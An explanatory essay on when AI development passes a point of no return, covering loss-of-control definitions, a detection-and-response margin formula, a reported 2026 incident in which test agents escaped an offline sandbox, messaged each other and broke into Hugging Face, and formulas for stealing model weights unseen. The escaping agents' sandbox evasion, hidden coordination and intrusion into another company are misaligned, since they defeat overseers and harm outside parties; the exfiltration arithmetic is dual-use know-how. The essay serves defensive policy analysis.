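# What makes a point of no return in AI development

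## What a point of no return is and how to time one

A point of no return is the moment after which a given group of people, with given means, can no longer prevent or undo an outcome. Pilots use the phrase for the point on a flight after which the aircraft lacks the fuel to return. Writers on artificial intelligence use it for the moment after which people can no longer stop or reverse a dangerous course of development. Researchers have proposed several ways of reaching one. Someone might steal or publish a powerful AI model, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers. AI systems might take over AI research and do it faster than people can check the work. Economies and armies might come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody can remove it.

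*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the date on which they lose the ability to make much difference. That date might come years before the one they tend to plan around, when AI systems hold firm political control and a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo had career advice in mind. A plan that takes a long time to produce results is a bad one if the results arrive after people have lost that ability, however far off the takeover itself may be. The essay credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same thought about threats to humanity in general, that what counts is "the time when you can do something about it".

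Kokotajlo sketched three scenarios in which it is already too late, though people still appear to be in charge. In one, a developer keeps a superhuman AI system locked in a test environment, nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will finish their own versions before anyone can persuade them to stop. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that a slowdown is politically impossible, while their abilities improve faster than the methods for keeping them under control. In the last, persuasion tools have made debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. No AI holds power in these scenarios, but people can no longer agree on a response and carry it out, which is much harder to observe than an AI system resisting shutdown.

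### The ball and the net

In the comments beneath the essay, a critic objected that a point of no return depends on someone's plan, while the essay treated it as a fact about the world. The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall. We can't say when it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground until someone specifies how they would catch it.

Suppose a 1 kg ball falls from rest, and the people trying to catch it have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) exceeds some limit X. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after t seconds its momentum is 9.8 × t. The net can hold it only until t = X / 9.8.

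A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. With a net of strength 19.6, the last chance to catch it comes at two seconds, when it still has 80 metres to fall and looks just like a ball that could be saved. With a net of strength 39.2, the last chance comes at four seconds. A net of strength 45 would hold the ball at any moment before it landed, so that fall has no point of no return. Because the date of the point of no return depends on the net, nobody can find the date first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

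Kokotajlo, whose essay speaks of the day "we AI risk reducers" lose their influence, agreed with this in reply and said that the point is always relative to a group and the influence it has now. Another participant pointed out that if a group's means include everything physically possible, a point of no return hardly ever arrives, since somebody could always happen to type out the code of a safe superintelligence. The means therefore have to be ones that the group has or could plausibly get in time.

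The critic's more troublesome objection was that people lose influence continuously, whereas a takeover has a date that a historian could record. By the critic's reasoning, people lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo had allowed for this in the essay's closing lines, where he wrote that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. The critic considered this the main fact about the subject and objected that the essay left it until the end. Kokotajlo answered that he measured from the present. He defined the point of no return as when people lose most of the influence they still have, so it lies ahead by definition, however much they have already lost. A different reader doubted that influence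 only declines, because people who come to understand a problem better can sometimes do more about it, even with less time left.

The critic seems right about the general case, but the concept still works if defined more carefully. Some processes have a sharp crossing (the event or change by which people pass a point of no return) once the group and its means are fixed. When someone steals a file, for example, the crossing happens when the last piece leaves the building. In gradual processes, such as a ministry's growing reliance on AI, the date depends on the threshold someone chooses. A usable claim about a point of no return therefore has to specify the group, the means and the outcome, as well as the threshold if the process is gradual.

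### Unable to stop and unwilling to stop

A later essay on the same theme distinguishes between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems have become powerful enough to keep humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or people's romantic lives. The essay's author thinks the soft point gets too little attention, is roughly as hard to come back from, and will quite likely arrive first.

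One reader thought the point of no return had already arrived. Another pointed out that OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then revived it for paying customers because the public liked it. This is weak evidence, since the company could reverse its decision again. The same reader also proposed a stronger candidate, the moment when even the people in charge can no longer find out that an AI system is misaligned (acting on goals its developers or users did not intend), or can find out but can no longer act on what they know.

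A more serious doubt about the soft point is that political will comes and goes. A government that would never restrict AI this year might do so after mass unemployment brings an anti-AI party to power, or after the leader of a large state becomes convinced of the danger. The essay's author replied that the term was meant for a world in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left. Under that definition, the soft point is a real point of no return, but the condition is much harder to meet. It requires that no election, crisis or change of leader could restore the will to act, not just that switching AI off would be unpopular or expensive. It is unclear how anyone would establish that in advance. A government that recovered the will would also still need the power to act on it.

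### Weights, and three grades of reversibility

How much people can undo also depends on what an AI model physically is. Most current models are neural networks, large webs of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Training the most capable models takes data centres full of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Running the finished model is called inference. A user supplies an input, such as a question, and the chips combine it with the weights to compute an output. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training.

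Once a model is trained, its weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or getting the developer's permission. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file. Copying the weights out of a developer's systems without authorisation is called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration if the model does the copying. A developer can stop inference on its own servers by switching them off, but this has no effect on copies on other people's servers.

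Changes can be sorted into three grades of reversibility. A change is reversible when the group can undo it with its ordinary means, as when a company withdraws a faulty update and restores the previous version. Some changes are reversible only with great difficulty. For example, a bank that has handed most of its back-office work to AI could in principle go back, but it would have to spend years hiring and training people and would lose business in the meantime. A change is practically irreversible when the group cannot get the means to undo it, even though undoing it is physically possible.

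Published weights belong in the last grade, irreversible. Everyone who downloaded the file could delete it, but nobody has a list of those people, let alone power over all of them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) write that model risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". People cannot take back the release, but they may still be able to prevent particular uses of the model that cause harm, so much of the damage can belong in a milder grade. Casper and Mindermann therefore want research on measures that work after a release, such as faster repair of vulnerable software and screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

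### What counts as loss of control

Governments and their advisers mostly discuss these questions as "loss of control", and they disagree on whether the term covers only cases where control cannot be regained.

The loosest of the influential definitions of loss of control is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it is one of four risks that providers under the Code must always assess, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The definition does not require the loss to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, point out that on this reading loss of control already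 happens. They give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Nobody could reliably direct the system for a moment, but people then regained control without difficulty.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, also uses a definition of loss of control that includes cases where recovery is possible. Under this definition, human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That suits a report about emergency response, which would have little purpose if recovery were never possible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses an even broader definition, which includes a system that merely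 operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

At the stricter end, Casper and Mindermann reserve "loss of control" for scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, used the same phrase. Stix and colleagues noticed that this wording leaves unclear whether a case counts if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and expense. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the phrase in its glossary, but its chapter on the subject describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". The term now spans the two upper grades of reversibility, so "loss of control" in that report does not necessarily mean something final.

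Writers also differ on whether loss of control requires something to take control away. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so broadly that their own control weakens. Their chapter covers only the active kind, whereas Casper and Mindermann include both in their definition. This choice determines whether economic dependence on AI counts as loss of control or as a separate problem.

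A graded scale avoids some of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sorts cases into levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and options for containment are limited. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would give warnings at the lower levels if someone is looking for them.

Stix and colleagues built the most detailed scale, with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way, which requires both keeping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already set off. For example, shutting down a system that has released a pathogen keeps it from doing more harm but doesn't stop the epidemic. The team compares interruption to stopping a row of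 dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is therefore different from irreversibility. A fire that destroys an archive and then burns out by itself has low persistence, but the loss is irreversible.

The team derived three classes from the two axes. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. The team marked where deviation ends with a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more (about $1.4 billion after inflation).

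The scale rests on little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the 12 falls in the deviation class. The team used the same dollar figure for both axes because they reasoned that longer-lasting harms tend to cost more. They acknowledge that this proxy is imperfect, and it is a real limitation for timing. A theft of model weights that has hurt nobody yet but that nobody can reverse should score low on severity and high on persistence, which is impossible when both axes use the same figure. They also excluded the slow disempowerment of people as too uncertain to include.

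Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People in that state can still withdraw the permissions, so they have not passed a point of no return. But from then on, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return may be very short.

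### The margin

Whether a stop comes in time depends on how fast the process runs compared with the people trying to stop it. A subtraction expresses this:

margin = time from first sign to crossing − detection delay − response time

The first sign is the earliest thing somebody could observe, whether or not anybody does. The detection delay runs from that sign until someone recognises what it is. The response time runs from recognition to an effective stop, including the time people spend deciding. A positive margin is time to spare, and a negative one is how late the stop comes.

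Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights out of a developer's network slowly, over 40 days, to avoid attention. The first sign is the first unusual outgoing traffic, and the crossing comes on day 40, when a complete copy exists outside the network. If the developer's security staff take 14 days to recognise the traffic as theft and 3 more to cut the connection, the margin is 40 − 14 − 3 = 23 days, and the intruder gets less than half of the weights.

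If recognition takes 122 days and nothing else changes, the margin is 40 − 122 − 3 = −85 days. The intruder has had the complete weights for 82 days by the time anyone understands the traffic, and the connection closes 3 days later. In real intrusions, recognition can be delayed by weeks or by months.

Changing the other terms shows where effort would help. With a 122-day detection delay, an instant response would still leave the developer 82 days late. Slowing the copy would work only if it took more than 125 days, over three times as long as before. With a 14-day delay, the response time can determine whether the developer acts in time. If the decision to cut the connection has to go through lawyers, executives and a government agency, and takes 30 days instead of 3, the margin falls from 23 days to −4.

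The time from the first sign to the point of no return is undefined until we specify who is trying to stop the process and with what means, because stronger means push that point later. In the theft example, the developer can act only within its own network. A state that could find and seize the intruder's computers before anyone made further copies would have a later point of no return, but it would probably also take longer to respond.

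The subtraction also applies to soft and hard points of no return. At a soft point, people recognise the problem but never reach a decision, so the response time is infinite. At a hard point, they reach a decision, but the AI systems prevent it from taking effect. If even the people in charge cannot discover that a system is misaligned, the detection delay is infinite instead.

A negative margin is final only where the loss is practically irreversible. If the loss can be reversed with great difficulty or expense, being late makes reversal more difficult or expensive, but the group can still choose to do it. Being eighty-five days late on a stolen file is therefore worse than being eighty-five days late on a bank's staffing, even if the stolen file does less immediate damage.

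Sometimes the first sign comes after the crossing. If an intruder copies the weights without leaving a trace, and the developer finds out only when a stranger offers the model for sale, the first term is negative and no response will be fast enough. Better monitoring might still help by giving an earlier sign.

When a process is gradual, the margin for stopping it depends on how hard reversal must be to count as a point of no return, so a report has to state that threshold. Imagine a tax office that hands more and more of its work to AI. Two years after the first sign of dependence, going back to human staff would take a year; five years after, it would take a decade. Suppose managers need 18 months to recognise the dependence and another 12 to halt it. The margin is 24 − 18 − 12 = −6 months if the threshold is a one-year reversal, and 60 − 18 − 12 = 30 months if it is a ten-year reversal.

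An average can also be misleading. If a developer recognises nine intrusions in ten after 14 days and the tenth after 122, the average detection delay is about 25 days, and the 40 days needed for copying seem to leave a margin of 12 days. But one theft in ten still succeeds, with 85 days to spare. An intruder who suspects discovery may also speed up the copying and finish in less than 40 days.

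## How long it takes to notice and stop

The detection delays in the theft example, 14 and 122 days, come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Mandiant tracks dwell time, which is how long intruders spend inside a network before someone discovers them. The median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers who get hired remotely under false identities. Some recent espionage software has stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep network logs for only 90 days, so a victim who discovers an intruder later than that can no longer find out how the break-in began.

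The sample consists of Mandiant's own investigations in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. It can't include intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true medians are probably higher. It also leaves out break-ins that companies handled alone or with another firm, and it's hard to guess whether that raises or lowers the figures.

The 14-day median also combines ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to get paid, with spies, who have reason to stay hidden. It therefore partly measures how soon criminals choose to reveal themselves. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024.

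Dwell time starts at the break-in, while the detection delay in the margin formula starts at the first observable sign. If an intruder leaves no trace for 30 days and security staff discover the break-in on day 44, the dwell time is 44 days and the detection delay is 14. Mandiant's figures are therefore best read as upper estimates of the detection delay for the intrusions in its sample.

Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Security teams now have almost no time to look into a routine alert before the hand-off, so Kutscher advises treating such alerts as warnings of a second intrusion.

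### Ten weeks at OpenAI

A developer watching its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) should notice trouble sooner than a company looking for a spy, because the agents run on its computers and it can record every command they issue. Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI took more than ten weeks after the first sign of trouble to understand the problem.

The trouble ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Agents got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI later published a technical report with a dated account, in which its staff had four chances to intervene:

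| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did | Days until July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No reported action | 46 |
| June 27 | An alert about network activity, which they traced to a hacking test | Let the test continue | 14 |
| July 5 | An alert, then evidence that agents had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline, restarted tests on July 7 | 6 |
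| July 19–20 | An alert, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests | −8 to −9 |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives July 9 as the start of the attack, two days before the first compromise in OpenAI's account.

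The earliest observable sign came on May 8, when an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and failed. From then until the first compromise was 64 days. If recognition came on July 20 and the tests stopped the same day, the detection delay was 73 days and the response time close to zero:

64 − 73 − 0 = −9 days

Someone could object that recognition came much earlier. On June 27 the responders worked out which test was causing the activity, and they knew that agents were using an internal service both to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. On that reading the detection delay was 50 days and the response time 23:

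64 − 50 − 23 = −9 days

The date we choose for the moment of recognition doesn't affect the margin, which depends only on the dates of the crossing and the stop, but it does change the remedy. If detection took 73 days, OpenAI needed better monitoring, whereas if the response took 23 days, it needed people to act on what they had already seen in the monitoring.

Starting the count on May 8 is also debatable, since the agents in May were working on other tasks. Staff could see a kind of behaviour then, and the attack on Hugging Face was one later result of it. By Mandiant's method, the delay was 11 days, from July 8, when agents reached the internet again, to the alert on July 19. That is slightly shorter than the delay at the typical company in Mandiant's sample.

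The nine-day delay did not make the harm irreversible in this case, because Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the agents had taken. It had already replaced two of them before OpenAI called. But the attack had ended a week before OpenAI stopped the tests, so stopping them did not help Hugging Face.

### Seeing a sign and acting on it

The four occasions went wrong in different ways. One team saw the agents' message board in May, and on-call responders came across it on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or understand its importance on July 6.

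The people who made the June 27 decision had some reason not to act, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Staff who see an agent probing a network during such a test have to judge whether it is attacking the intended target, and usually it is. Stopping every test at the first odd network activity would make testing very slow. Still, the responders had found agents using a shared service in a way nobody had planned, and pausing for a day to find out why would have done little harm compared with what followed.

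On July 5 they took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. If the agents learned the behaviour then, repairing the service could not remove it. The July 5 shutdown doesn't count as an effective stop when measuring the margin, because it ended one instance of the behaviour and left the cause in place.

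Between July 11 and July 19, OpenAI failed to notice that agents were inside another company's systems, and its staff received no alert about it. The alert they eventually received was about other agents, which had misbehaved within OpenAI's own infrastructure but played no part in the attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

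OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues more harshly that agents probed their surroundings and communicated more and more often during training, that this was not well hidden, and that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to customers' use would have caught it. OpenAI's own check supports the last point. The company had not connected its products' automatic review system to these tests, but when staff ran it on a set of the agents' records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

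California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the published dates suggest that in the weeks before July 11 OpenAI mainly failed to pass on and act on information, since staff had one sighting and two alerts. A more sensitive detector would have helped in the week after, too late to prevent the break-in but early enough to cut it short.

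Speed makes this worse. Forlini reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. That works out to roughly five actions a minute, day and night, which gives defenders less time to meet and deliberate than a human intruder who tries a few things each evening. In its own account of the lessons, OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

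### How typical the case is

According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may not have involved attacks on outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and withholding details of the full set of cases. Without dates for the other cases, nobody outside the company can say whether a ten-week delay is normal or unusually long.

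Similar behaviour has turned up in government tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's model Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Such a count is evidence of how often agents misbehave under observation, but it doesn't measure how long the same behaviour would go unnoticed in a company where fewer people are watching.

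Like Mandiant's sample, the public record of AI incidents includes only those that someone has noticed. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and disclosed it within days. If an agent took something from a less attentive company, the incident might not appear in any timeline yet.

### From decision to stop

OpenAI ended the tests quickly once it had decided to stop, but it took longer to shut down the models behind them. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models that had driven most of the attack, and had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed and which had been running with little traffic. Nine days passed between recognition and the last shutdown, even though the company owned the models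 and wanted them off. If the goal had been to prevent any further activity by that model family, the response time would have been nine days rather than zero.

OpenAI then slowed its development more broadly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

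Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI's rules had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The pause is evidence that a leading developer can interrupt its own training for weeks, but weaker evidence of how quickly a developer would do so without both a public embarrassment and a written commitment.

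The August announcement also set time limits for responding to future incidents. When monitoring picks up worrying activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it watches.

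The first known test of the new arrangements came on September 20, when an agent in an exercise that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. It tried the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff received an alert, but the automatic stop did not work, and they ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. They were supposed to do so within half an hour. Staff noticed the problem promptly this time, and the delay was in stopping the run.

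OpenAI's second pause was broader than the first. The company stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI has since trained its most advanced models without live internet access.

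In November OpenAI also introduced a central switch, which it describes in *Control Room*. Every research job that uses a model must register and receive an identifier. Each time the job requests more output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws the permission, and output ends within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the switch fails, the software refuses all requests.

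The register of running jobs may matter as much as the speed of stopping them. OpenAI's staff did not find the last version of the model family until July 29, and a complete register would have shortened the search. The switch also works without relying on the job's own code, which researchers change all the time.

The switch takes 35 seconds, counted from when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the agents. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the switch accounts for about 1% of the total time. At the July pace of five actions a minute, agents could take about 300 actions in that hour and three more in the last 35 seconds. They could have taken about 750 during the two and a half hours on September 20.

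False alarms will make it harder to decide whether to stop a job. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent jobs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. The teams would get ten false alarms a day and spend up to five hours checking them. At one in 100, they would get 100 false alarms and spend up to 50 hours. They could then pause jobs without checking, which delays research, or dismiss alarms without checking, which is how the June 27 incident happened. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the switch or how many of the stops were false alarms.

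Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already set up. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The agents had also stored files with an outside service. The 35-second figure applies only to jobs on OpenAI's research systems.

### When outsiders find out

For anyone outside the developer, the detection delay includes the time until the developer tells them. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age, identifies a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reports that the government heard about the breach only in September, two to four months later.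 The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not have started to limit any damage before it heard about the breach.

Two sets of rules now limit how long developers can wait to report an incident. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU's Code of Practice gives providers who have signed it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. CPO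 Magazine reports that Illinois legislators have passed a bill with a 72-hour limit for critical safety failures.

California's definition is much narrower than the European one. Under SB 53, theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the European Code, developers have five days to report a serious breach in which someone copies the weights, even if nobody has been harmed. The European rule is more useful for irreversible losses, because the chance to contain a stolen model may be gone by the time it injures somebody.

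The two regimes less clearly cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with both, applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

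All of these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If they had applied to the Hugging Face case, counting from July 20, the 72-hour limit would have expired on July 23, the European five days on July 25 and California's 15 days on August 4. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before any of these deadlines but ten weeks after agents had started leaving each other messages. The rules would not have shortened those ten weeks, and a company that monitors its agents less closely will have fewer incidents to report. If the authorities pass the reports on, other developers might recognise a similar pattern sooner. The reports would have done little for Australia, because those under SB 53 go to California and those under the Code go to European authorities.

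## Theft of model weights

Developers can't disable stolen weights the way Hugging Face disabled its stolen credentials by replacing them, because a copy of the weights keeps working whatever they do to the original. The thief can also make more copies, so a government that seizes one computer with the weights on it can't tell how many other copies exist.

A developer may never learn that its model weights were stolen. The original file stays in place, the service runs as before, and a thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to reveal the theft. In Mandiant's investigations, spies go unnoticed for a median of 122 days. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, reports that most of the advanced intrusions on record lasted years before discovery. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the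 best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of publicly known thefts would therefore be weak evidence that no state holds a stolen leading model. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and both leaks are known because the files appeared in public.

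### The race

Leading models are large files, so copying one out over a network can take a while, and the developer might notice in the meantime. Two formulas describe the race:

days needed = size of the file ÷ daily outflow

chance of finishing unseen = (1 − p)^days

Suppose the file of model weights is one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), the intruder sends out 20 gigabytes a day, and the developer has a 2% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The copy takes 1,000 / 20 = 50 days, and the chance of finishing undetected is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With a file a tenth the size, the copy takes 5 days and the chance is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

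Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights could cut the time an attacker needs to copy them from months to days. Better monitoring can't easily make up for that. To hold the intruder's chance of success to 10%, a developer needs about a 4.5% chance of detecting the theft each day if the copying takes 50 days, but about 37% if it takes 5.

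Mandiant's dwell times give a rough idea of what p might be. If the chance of detection is the same every day, each median corresponds to a particular p:

| Median time to discovery | p | 50-day copy finishes unseen | 5-day copy finishes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 4.8% | 8% | 78% |
| 34 days (the example above) | 2% | 36% | 90% |
| 122 days (espionage) | 0.6% | 75% | 97% |

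Real detection rates aren't constant, and an intruder may spend weeks in a network before copying anything, which gives the developer more chances to detect the intrusion. Still, in every row, a five-day copy usually succeeds, even against a developer that finds intruders as fast as the typical company in Mandiant's sample.

Brown and colleagues assumed a much larger file, about 3.6 terabytes, and a much lower daily chance of detection (p), 0.1%. Stealing that file at 20 gigabytes a day would take 180 days. The intruder would have an 84% chance of finishing undetected if p were 0.1%, but less than a 3% chance if p were 2%. They call the value of p highly situational, and no developer has published one, so the formula is better for comparing defences than for predicting thefts.

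They also acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that an intruder who sends data faster might be easier to catch. If the intruder in the first example doubles the outflow to 40 gigabytes a day, the copy takes 25 days, and with p still at 2% the chance of success rises from 36% to 60%. But if p also doubles, the chance stays at 36%, and if p quadruples, it falls to 12%. Whether copying faster helps the intruder depends on how closely the developer monitors the volume of outgoing data.

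Detection also has to come early enough for someone to cut the connection before the copy finishes. If cutting it takes three days, a 50-day copy can be stopped only if it is detected in the first 47 days, and the intruder's chance of success rises from 36% to 39%. A five-day copy has to be detected in the first two days, and the chance rises from 90% to 96%.

Brown and colleagues tested a way to trace a stolen model by hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when the developer's servers held that copy. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The developer could use the mark to identify which data centre had leaked, but only if it could inspect the stolen file. A thief can prevent that by keeping the file private, and tracing the copy wouldn't recover it.

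### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood that a theft succeeds depends on who attempts it. RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
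| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept on servers only, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
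| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for espionage. RAND's SL4 attackers include states that can mount more than 100 espionage operations a year, whereas SL5 covers the handful of operations that a top state prioritises. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

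The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about limiting the amount of data that a system holding the weights can send out (the denominator in the race formula). Some considered this limit an incredibly useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm such use.

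A developer's security is also only as strong as its weakest part. If the developer guards its main copy of the weights at SL4 but a researcher keeps a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief will target the second copy.

### Where the leading developers stand

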